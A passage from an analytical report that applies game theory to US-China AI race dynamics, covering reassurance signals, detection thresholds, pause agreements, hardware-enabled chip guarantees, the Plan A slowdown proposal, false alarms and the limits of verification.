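| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Prevents exploitation if the cost is at least the gain from dominance |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Same as tying hands |

Sunk costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive government would copy any signal that a restrained one would be willing to send. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a preventive war would mean a loss of 10 for the United States, and that dominance would be worth 50 to an aggressive US government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to send a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 60, because it would avoid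 the war and later gain the 50.

Tying hands instead attaches a penalty to breaking the promise. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive government gains nothing by breaking it. China still doesn't learn which kind of government it faces, but it can be confident of compliance without trusting the government's motives. This kind of signal can reveal motives only in the special case where an aggressive government so dislikes leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight now.

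A cost that large is hard to find. Breaking a public promise usually damages a president's reputation, but American voters might not mind if the promise was to a foreign adversary, and a dominant country might stop caring what others think. Patell and Guest suggest a reducible cost instead. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. But the United States might become rich enough to ignore the loss or strong enough to take the chips back. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

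Another option is "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling impossible instead of just discouraging it, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make a model refuse reliably, and a rival would also have to be sure that America had no secret models without the safeguard.

Motives can also change, because leaders leave office and power may alter those who stay. If China would lose 10 units of value from a war and 100 from being dominated, the paper's formula implies that China will attack if it sees more than a 10% chance that a restrained America will turn aggressive.

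This is a severe test, because it assumes that China is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think uncertainty makes reassurance easier. If China saw a 50% chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 50% chance that America would get it if so, it could believe there was a 40% chance of America using it and still put the total risk at only 10%. Several weak signals together might then be enough to reassure China. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and giving Congress more say over the use of force.

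They argue that research on making AI follow instructions signals little by itself, because governments and developers already want it for their own reasons. Such research could still be good evidence that a government fears losing control of AI, and that fear is one reason it might prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. But a government that meant to dominate its rivals would also need controllable AI.

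### Learning how far ahead a rival is

A government may know its rival's motives and still misjudge its capabilities. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous technology. Each divides its effort between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes disaster less likely. A disaster harms both equally.

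Learning the rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. If the states find that one is far ahead, the leader can be careful and still stay ahead, and the laggard has less reason to take chances. If they find that they are close, both skimp on safety.

The effect is easiest to see when the slightest lead decides the race. Suppose full safety uses up one unit of capability, and losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth a tenth as much as winning. A leader that is 0.9 units ahead can be fully safe. With a lead of 0.45, it accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and with a lead of 0.09, a 90% chance. When luck matters more, neither side gains much by reducing safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when small leads are very likely to decide the race.

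The historical examples fit the pattern loosely. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them fast. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have slowed this race, but in another case it sped up the American effort. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it had underestimated its rival, and President Eisenhower sped up a delayed satellite project in response. These cases are better evidence about how fast rivals move than about the risk of disaster.

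Bessent told Axios that exchanging information about the capabilities of AI models in development was probably unnecessary, according to MK.ru's Russian account of the interview, *Бессент проговорился о планах США и КНР в сфере ИИ* (2026). Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives him some support if China is only slightly behind and a small lead would be decisive. Fudenberg and Koh reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that hidden capabilities make it harder for competitors to pace themselves. In their model, each side can keep watching the other and respond if it speeds up, whereas in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model each side chooses its level of safety only once. Information about capabilities is therefore more likely to help if each government can also see and react to what the other does next.

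### Reading motives from interests

One objection is that governments don't need signals, because they can work out a rival's motives from its interests. China, for example, can see that the United States would suffer from a runaway AI as much as anyone.

The objection is right about some cases, since no government has to prove that it would dislike an AI accident in its own hospitals. But in the worked example, every government knows that 90% of its possible rivals prefer mutual restraint, and they all race anyway. They would need to know roughly how much confidence their particular rival requires, which depends on how its leaders weigh catastrophe against domination. A foreign analyst who knew only America's interests could not have predicted that Trump and Amodei would disagree about slowing down.

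Judging a rival by its interests can also make fear worse. If AI gave the United States the power to dominate China with little risk or loss to itself, a Chinese analyst who looked only at interests would expect the United States to use that power, whatever its current leaders intended.

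## Making cheating unprofitable

Suppose reassurance fails, and each government is sure, rightly, that the other would race ahead alone if it could get away with it. They are then in a prisoner's dilemma, and if they choose only once, both race. They may still hold back if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, or if each is likely enough to catch the other cheating before the cheater gains an advantage.

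### Repeated dealings

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that cooperation depends less on trust than on how durable the relationship is. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. His best-known real example came from the First World War, where enemy infantry units that faced each other for weeks often avoided shooting to kill. They had no reason to expect goodwill, but each side could retaliate the next day.

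Suppose the United States and China each choose between restraint and racing every year. Each holds back until the other races, then races every year after that. Let f be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. It depends on the government's patience and on the chance that the relationship lasts another year. If that chance is 90%, and the government values a certain payoff next year at 95% of the same payoff this year, f is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

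A government that keeps holding back gets R every year. One that cheats gets T once and P in every later year. The current year carries a share 1 − f of the total weight, and all later years together carry f, so restraint is at least as good when

R ≥ (1 − f) × T + f × P,

which means

f ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, R was 0, P was −20 and T was 10, so f must be at least 10/30, or one-third. If f reflected only the chance of another round, the relationship would have to last at least one and a half rounds on average. If a larger prize for racing alone raised T to 200, f would have to be at least 200/220, or about 0.91, and the relationship would have to last at least 11 rounds on average.

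Neither government has to think well of the other or believe that it is unusually determined to retaliate, because once one side races permanently, racing is the other's best choice anyway. But each must expect the relationship to continue. If both know which round will be the last, both will race in it. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they will race in that one too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

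The length of a round, which is the time a rival takes to notice cheating and respond, also matters. When T is 200, a government with a yearly weight of 0.855 would cheat if it expected a year's head start. If it expected a response within a month, its weight on the next round would be about 0.99, and the government would not cheat.

Tit for tat is a milder threat, because a government that cheats can restore cooperation by holding back again and accepting one round of exploitation. For it to work, f must also be at least (T − R) / (R − S). With T at 10 and S at −40, this minimum is 0.25. With T at 200 it is 5, which is higher than f can go, so a government would rather alternate between dominating its rival and being dominated than keep holding back.

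### Catching a single breach

Rivals can also deter cheating without any later rounds, if they can discover it in time. Let x be the probability that a government detects its rival's breach early enough to start racing too. The cheat then ends up in a mutual race and gets P. If it escapes detection, it gets T. Cheating on a rival that holds back doesn't pay when

R ≥ (1 − x) × T + x × P,

which gives x ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), the same fraction as before. In both cases the cheat gets a mixture of T and P. With repeated dealings, P arrives later and f is the weight on it. With a single breach, P arrives only if the rival notices, and x is the chance of that. So a one-in-three chance of timely detection deters cheating when T is 10, but when T is 200 the chance must be about 91%.

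A heavier punishment lowers the detection probability needed to deter cheating. If sanctions also cut a cheat's payoff by 100, a probability of about 63% would be enough even with T at 200. But the injured side would have to be able and willing to impose the sanctions.

Detection also protects the side that holds back, because that side can join the race in time and get P instead of S. It therefore needs less confidence in its rival. The table shows how much less, with T = 10, R = 0, P = −20 and S = −40.

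| Chance of timely detection | Expected payoff from cheating on a rival that holds back | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | −5 | 67% |
| 80% | −14 | 22% |
| 95% | −18.5 | 5% |

When the chance of detection is exactly one-third, cheating brings no gain, but a government still has to be certain that its rival will comply. Above one-third, the game becomes a stag hunt, and better detection steadily lowers the confidence each side needs in the other's compliance, though never to zero.

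### What a decisive advantage changes

A decisive advantage makes T very large and also frees the side that holds it from fear of retaliation. The loser can't force the winner back into a mutual race, so the winner gets T this year and every year after. Because T is higher than R in every round, no weight on the future would deter cheating. Patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient government values permanent domination more than an impatient one does.

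Late detection fails for the same reason. If the loser discovers the secret project only after the winner has pulled away, it has no useful response left. Whether either method works therefore depends on whether a rival can discover the project and respond before it produces a decisive advantage.

### An agreement that gets harder to keep

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how that time changes while an agreement is in force. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a country that leads in AI and a follower six months behind. They are considering a 36-month pause, and each would cheat if it paid. At each date on which they review the pause, they move in this order:

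1. The leader proposes how intensively to monitor both countries.
2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
3. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance. Each then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or secretly advance.
4. If only one advances, the monitoring may expose it. More intensive monitoring produces more findings per month on average.
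5. If a finding comes in time, the country that paused either restarts development, which leads to a contested race, or keeps waiting.

A cheat that isn't caught in time has won, and the other country gets no later chance to punish it.

Gan writes C for mutual restraint and R for a contested race, but this report keeps R for mutual restraint and P for a mutual race. In this notation, the payoffs in Gan's main example are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6, calculated from assumed values. Each country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, and the two countries share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

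The fraction (T − R) / (T − P) is 0.7/2.2, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating. At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, so even light monitoring that would take 31 months on average to find a secret project is enough to deter one.

This standard is surprisingly low, and it would worry a cautious government because a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The leader therefore has to be right about how much its rival values winning. If control were worth 10 instead of 4, the required detection probability under the same formulas would be 54%. To keep a cheat's chance of success below 10%, the countries would need more than three times as much monitoring as either would be willing to pay for in the main example.

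Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than a mutual race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the assumed price, that buys enough monitoring to deter a breakout only if the breakout takes at least 6.9 months.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the example. The gap between the two countries' AI doesn't change, but a secret project that starts later can use more computing power and so catch up sooner. Monitoring must then become more intensive to detect the project in time.

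| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Findings per month needed to deter it | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. They can sustain the pause only until month 18.9. Fixed rules for inspectors would fail for a similar reason. If inspectors take ten months to find a secret project, that is soon enough for a project that starts on the first day of the pause, but too late for one that starts a year in.

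The date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last month the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Restarting after a finding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
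| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |
| The two are equal in every way, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The follower in the main example catches up slowly because 81% of its early progress comes from ideas that leak from the leader, and these run out as it nears a leader that has stopped. A rival that relies on its own research wouldn't slow down in this way. This makes the model less encouraging for two countries that are close to each other in AI development, which is how Lim and Kok describe the United States and China.

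In the model, fear of catastrophe can either help or hinder cooperation. A leader that discovers cheating will restart only if it prefers a contested race to waiting. Gan tests a harsher case in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. At first the leader would rather let the follower win than join such a race, so its threat to restart is not believable, as in the game of chicken. After six months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to be believable, and the agreement can hold from about month 6 to month 10. When a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the countries stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

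The numbers of months are illustrative, since nobody has measured these payoffs. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive defeat, but in the same simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level of AI first. If finishing first were what mattered, this follower's cheating would not be decisive.

### Chips that limit the gain

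Designers can try to reduce what a cheater would gain instead of improving detection. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a secure processor to AI chips. The processor could prove what the chips have been used for or restrict what they can do.

In their model, mutual restraint is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If winning safely is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, cheating is better than restraint only if the cheat would win the race more than 74% of the time. Fast detection keeps the cheat's chance of winning closer to 50%. But if winning is worth 2, a 56% chance of winning is enough to make cheating worthwhile. A country already well ahead may not join at all. If winning is worth 1.5, a country that expects to win 80% of the time gets 1.08 by racing, compared with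 1 from restraint, so its rival would have to offer it something extra.

Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of agreement. In the first, the chips only provide evidence, and governments respond to a violation by leaving the agreement or retaliating in other ways. In the second, the chips themselves block forbidden work. They accept new rules only when all or most of the participating governments have signed them, so no government can release its own chips from the agreement. A country that can make AI chips could still leave by producing ones without the safeguard, but this would take time and give others a chance to react.

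Chips that enforce the rules are not clearly safer than chips that only provide evidence. If chips only provide evidence, a government that quits the agreement can immediately use its whole stock for forbidden work. If chips enforce the rules, a government that secretly finds a way around them could race while its rivals are still restricted, and it gains more from doing so when the chips restrict those rivals more effectively.

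The proposal also leaves much of the punishment to governments. Aarne and Petrie assume that states can deter detectable attacks on the system by retaliating. In their model, the injured side abandons the agreement and races, as in the calculations above. If hardware keeps the cheat's lead small, this threat can be enough to deter cheating, but hardware can't make a government carry it out. A cap on the total computing power in data centres, another measure in the report, would also address the cause of the shrinking response time in Gan's model if governments accepted it.

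### Plan A and reversible progress

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, propose a way to let computing power grow without letting a cheater benefit. The scenario, published in July 2026, calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In it, the two countries make the deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

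In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said he and his colleagues "assume that the US and China don't trust each other at all". Under their plan, both governments would declare and inspect their AI chips and publish the research done in their leading data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, partly because most are in data centres too large to hide. A secret project using the rest would be too slow to overtake the open ones in the short term.

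Kokotajlo worries more about what happens if the deal collapses. Countries that were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, because they would have built many more data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, also ranks the deal's collapse as a greater danger than secret projects.

The plan would make each country's new computing power easy for its rival to destroy. Each country's new chips could need regular codes from the other country to keep working. Each could also build its new data centres abroad, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The other country could seize them there with less risk of a world war than by firing missiles at its rival's territory. A cheat would lose the data centres it needed to get ahead, which lowers T. If both sides lost their new data centres, they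 would return roughly to where they were before the deal.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that much depends on this safeguard. Using the group's own estimates, it calculates that a leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year without the deal could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A cheat could also start using every dangerous technique that companies had published but been barred from using. The rival would have to detect the breach, decide to destroy the data centres and then destroy them, perhaps all within days.

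Deciding to punish a breach is the hardest part. In nuclear deterrence, a country refrains from attacking because its rival would strike back. Here the same fear would discourage the country that was supposed to punish the cheat, because destroying the cheat's data centres would mean losing its own. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because punishing an American breach could make it more likely to lose the race that followed. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but Forethought calculates that it would have only a tenth as much if both sides lost their new data centres.

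Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the cost should be enormous, so that neither country would threaten to destroy data centres over a trade dispute. He conceded that if the danger seemed moderate, the others might be too afraid of the economic damage to act, and the cheat could call their bluff. He thinks even this would be better than the present course, because researchers would have had years to make AI safer. That may be true, but it is an argument for the slowdown more than for the threat. His concession also means that the plan deters only breaches that look frightening enough to justify wrecking one's own economy.

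As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting AI systems destroy data centres automatically when they detect a violation, which would remove the hesitation but also any chance to correct a mistake. It leans instead toward having governments ban new computing power and let software improve slowly. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but noted that an algorithm, unlike a data centre, can't be destroyed once it has been invented.

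More participants would make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up, China might be the only other participant able to reach some of its data centres. The United States would then have to rely on China to stop a European breach, even though the plan was built for two countries that assume the worst of each other. China and Europe could also cheat together.

Both countries would also have to want the deal. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing for ChinaTalk, warns that Beijing may see Plan A as a covert attempt to contain China. Kokotajlo thinks China would refuse as long as it believed it would gain by waiting, but might agree once it realised it couldn't catch up.

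### False alarms

All these calculations assume that a finding of cheating is correct. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied what happens when it may be wrong. They modeled a cartel whose companies have agreed to produce less to keep prices high. Each company can see the market price but not how much the others produce, so when the price falls, it can't tell whether another company cheated or customers bought less.

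Whenever the price falls below a certain level, the companies all raise production for a set period and then return to the agreement. This deters cheating, so nobody cheats, and every company knows it. They must still punish each other when weak demand pushes the price below that level. If they excused a low price because they believed the others were honest, a company could cheat and blame weak demand.

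The same can happen to two governments with an AI agreement. Suppose again that T = 10, R = 0 and P = −20, and that each government puts a weight of 0.9 on the next year. Cheating sets off an alarm half the time, but a false alarm goes off in 5% of years. After any alarm, both governments race for a fixed period and then return to restraint.

Punishing cheating with one year of racing isn't enough to deter it. Cheating makes an alarm 45 percentage points more likely, so the expected loss from the punishment is about 8, less than the 10 gained by cheating. Two years of racing raise the expected loss to about 14, which is enough. But even if both governments always comply, a false alarm will set off two years of racing about once every 20 years of restraint, so they will spend about 9% of the time punishing each other when neither has cheated.

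In a cartel, this means some lost profit, but with AI it could be fatal. If each year of racing carried the earlier one-in-five chance of catastrophe, the chance over two years would be 36%. A punishment that can be stopped and reversed, such as a ban on chip sales, would be much safer, provided it hurt enough to deter cheating. Destroying data centres is poorly suited to a system that sometimes gives false alarms, especially if a machine makes the decision.

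Governments could wait for stronger evidence before responding, but they would miss more real breaches and might need a harsher punishment for the ones they caught. Under simple tit-for-tat retaliation, if one government races after a false alarm, the other races the following year in response, and they can go on taking turns indefinitely.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country caught in a violation could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild confidence. A country wrongly accused could do the same. This gives its rival a reason to delay punishment, provided a cheating country couldn't use the delay to get decisively ahead.

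The agreement can work without trust in motives, but trust would help. If the two governments trusted each other's motives, they could investigate an alarm and carry on, because neither would expect the other to take advantage of leniency. If they assumed the worst, they would have to punish some honest mistakes.

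## What verification still leaves to trust

The calculations so far have taken the chance of detecting a breach as given. To detect cheating on an AI agreement, a government has to learn what is happening inside its rival's data centres, which usually requires the rival's permission.

### What inspectors could check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into three tasks. The first is finding the AI chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. The second is showing that known chips aren't carrying out a banned training run. Each data centre would keep records of what its chips did, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the work to check the records. The third is confirming that a safety test examined the real model and not a safer substitute.

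The second task is essentially accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If a banned run would take 2 million, inspectors have to account for more than 5.2 million before they can rule one out.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that inspections could begin immediately but that most other methods needed years of research. Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) and came to much the same conclusion.

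| Method | What it can show | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Which chips are there | Usable now |
| Monitoring electricity | That a large computing site is running | Usable now, but only for rough detection |
| Classifying work from power and network data | Whether chips are training AI | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Timing a chip's replies to distant servers | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term |
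| A meter on the chip | How much computation it has done | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |
| Cryptographic records of training | That a run happened as declared | Needs research |

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. As a last resort, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify, which would be reliable but expensive.

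None of these methods helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this the weakest part of any agreement based on chips. Public sources identify the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million, or 5% of the total. The AI Futures Project's estimate for Plan A implied only 1.5%, though the Project assumed that governments would help.

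Satellites can find a site with about 10,000 H100 chips (a common Nvidia model) by its cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that a government was trying to hide. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

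### Access that also exposes secrets

The methods that are ready now tend to need the most access, and inspectors who look for cheating will see other things as well. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main obstacle to limiting arms. They note that a state can always prove it is complying by letting its rival look anywhere. With enough monitoring, the rival would detect cheating at once and there would be "no need for trust", yet states rarely agree to such access.

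In their model, one state could arm secretly and another monitors it. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency.** Cheating must be likely enough to come to light that the first state prefers to comply.
- **Security.** Monitoring must not reveal so much that the second state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement.

The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second a maximum. In the earlier examples, inspections needed at least about a 33% chance of detecting a breach when racing alone was worth 10, and about 91% when it was worth 200. Suppose China could safely open its data centres enough to give the United States a 50% chance, but opening them further would show the United States how to cripple Chinese computing in a war. The two countries could then reach an agreement if racing alone was worth 10, but not if it was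 worth 200, even though both would be better off with an agreement.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two rival states can agree without inspections if each can monitor the other well enough with its own spies and satellites. If they can't, they can still agree on inspections that reveal enough to detect cheating, as long as those inspections don't reveal so much that they endanger the inspected state. Otherwise they make no agreement.

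If openness exposes nothing useful, an agreement is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the victim would see a breach immediately and could respond as fast as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. This may not hold for AI, because in both Gan's pause and Plan A, the longer the agreement lasts, the less time the victim has to respond.

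Fear of exposing secrets has limited past arms control agreements. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in docks that spies could watch. They couldn't agree on aircraft or armies, because civilian factories and workers could switch to military use and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain didn't want inspectors to discover how low its military supplies were, because if France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

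Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

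Negotiators can sometimes limit the secrets that inspections expose. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles relied partly on a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

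Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, and other causes contributed to each. They calculate that the arms races in their cases make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That shows the cases were important, but not that the conflict between transparency and security caused 40% of all arming.

AI fits neither requirement well. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, computations leave no physical traces. An inspector therefore has to look more closely at what a chip is doing to know whether the computation is allowed, and the same building may contain a company's most valuable model or military work.

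### When better analysis makes agreement harder

AI could help inspectors find violations in large amounts of data, but Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that this could make agreement harder. In his example, the United States and China promise to declare every training run above a certain size. Records that show whether they kept this promise could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. The rival could also store the records and analyse them later with better AI.

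Daley thinks the inspected government would respond by sharing less. Its rival would then be less certain of compliance and ask for more access, while opponents of the agreement at home would use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks. These demands would make the inspected government more afraid of spying. Daley concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

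In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis reduces the amount of data a monitor needs, but also the amount the other side can safely provide. Daley has no measurements showing which effect is larger. Coe and Vaynman expect better technology to help overall, because satellites made some Cold War agreements possible without inspections. But satellites can photograph missile silos without the other government's help, while a monitor gets records of chip use only if that government agrees to hand them over. Daley's warning is therefore more convincing about records than about satellite images.

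Daley's main remedy is equipment that reports only whether a government is complying and lets that government check what information has left the building. The secure processors that Aarne and Petrie propose might do this by checking compliance on the chip itself. Cryptographers can also prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say this takes too much computation for most uses in AI. Ansari says the current security features on Nvidia's chips don't cover work spread over several chips, while training a leading model takes hundreds or thousands. Daley calls it conjecture that such equipment would hold up against a determined state.

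### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. They use a framework from Vaynman and Volpe (2023). *Dual Use Deception* compares 24 military technologies by how easy it is to tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and economies use each technology. Long-range missiles are among the easiest to limit because they have few uses and the military ones are easy to identify. States have almost never agreed to limit technologies like drones and cyber weapons, which have many uses that are hard to identify as military or civilian.

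Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general is like drones. But they think a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which satellites could easily detect, and that no economy would depend on superintelligence before it existed. States could protect their military secrets by keeping military AI in separate buildings. They might also accept losing some secrets, because preventing a race would be so valuable.

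This argument works best for a huge project that nobody is trying to hide. Scher and Thiergart expect a government breaking an agreement to spread the training over many smaller sites. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that distributed training, or more efficient algorithms, would make control harder. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, though these models had at most 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the largest models. Spreading the work also slows it down. Katzke and Futerman are probably right that a government couldn't openly race without its rival noticing, but it might still cheat more slowly and on a smaller scale.

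### How much evidence is enough

Measurements can show how often an instrument will miss a breach, but governments have to decide what miss rate is acceptable. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), Nancy Gallagher studied American debates over nuclear test bans from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that prevailing assumptions about verification made stable agreements harder to reach.

Daley's example is the debate over a nuclear test ban. A country can muffle an underground test by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be fairly easy and treated any chance of an undetected test as a fatal flaw. Supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. The physics limited what either side could plausibly claim, but didn't determine how much risk to accept. An earlier article with the same title, *The politics of verification* (1993),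 is harsher and accuses opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainty because they wanted testing to continue.

Political judgment would matter even if everyone argued honestly. Two American officials could agree that cameras and satellites had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, yet one could think that was plenty and the other that it was far too low, because they disagreed about how much China wanted to win.

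An AI agreement would raise the same questions. If inspectors can't rule out a secret site with 50,000 chips, a critic might call the agreement worthless and a supporter might say such a site would be too slow to matter. The supporter might be right one year and wrong a few years later, as better algorithms let developers build more capable AI with the same chips.

### How suspicion changes the meaning of an alarm

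Prior suspicion also affects how a government interprets a monitor's findings. Suppose the monitor sounds an alarm in 80% of cases where the rival is in breach and 10% of cases where it is complying. After one alarm, the government's estimate of the chance of a breach still depends on how likely it thought a breach was beforehand.

In 1,000 such cases, an observer who thinks 5% are breaches expects 50 breaches, 40 of which set off the alarm, and 950 honest cases, 95 of which also set it off. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, so after an alarm this observer puts the chance of a breach at about 30%. A more suspicious observer who starts at 40% expects 320 real alarms and 60 false ones, and puts the chance at 84%.

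Before the alarm, both thought the rival was probably complying. After it, the first still thinks so, but the second does not. If each would stay in an agreement only while it thought the rival was probably complying, the first would stay and the second would leave, even though they agree about how accurate the monitor is and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

Better evidence reduces the difference.

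| What the monitoring shows | Chance of a breach, starting from 5% | Chance of a breach, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 30% | 84% |
| Two alarms from independent monitors | 77% | 98% |
| One alarm from a monitor with 1% false alarms | 81% | 98% |
| No alarm | 1% | 13% |

The last row shows how verification can build confidence. A second independent check with no alarm would lower the suspicious observer's estimate from 13% to about 3%. But if the monitor caught only 20% of breaches, one check without an alarm would lower it only from 40% to 37%. US intelligence agencies were in roughly this position with Iraq. They knew that Iraq was good at hiding weapons, so they weren't surprised to find little direct evidence and still believed that it had weapons programmes.

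Katzke and Futerman could object that a government should start with little suspicion if it knows its rival gains nothing by cheating, but thinking the rival has nothing to gain is a belief about its motives.

The figures of 80% and 10% are invented, and real ones are scarce. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from electricity use. Some classifiers that also use network data are 95% accurate, but researchers haven't systematically tested them against operators trying to fool them. If a monitor wrongly flagged even 5% of 1,000 honest data centres, the two governments would have 50 false alarms to investigate.

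### What each government still has to trust

If American inspectors visit Chinese data centres, the United States relies on its own people, while China has to trust the Americans not to exploit whatever else they see. An international team would replace some of this trust with trust in a third party, but each government would still have to believe that the other hadn't infiltrated the team, as the CIA infiltrated the UN inspection team in Iraq.

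Inspectors also need permission to look. At North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site, they could visit only three of the many buildings, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a country that wants an inspection needs 30 votes from a 51-member council.

Trusting the equipment is mostly an engineering problem. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want the designs of secure processors to be public so that every government can check them. But a public design doesn't prove that a particular chip follows it. The security of Nvidia's H100 depends on secret keys installed during manufacturing. If China relied on such a chip, it would have to trust that nobody in the United States had kept a copy of the keys. Taking apart randomly chosen chips would help detect hidden circuits, but not copied keys. Equipment can also fail even if everyone acts in good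 faith. Ansari notes that researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections on Intel processors.

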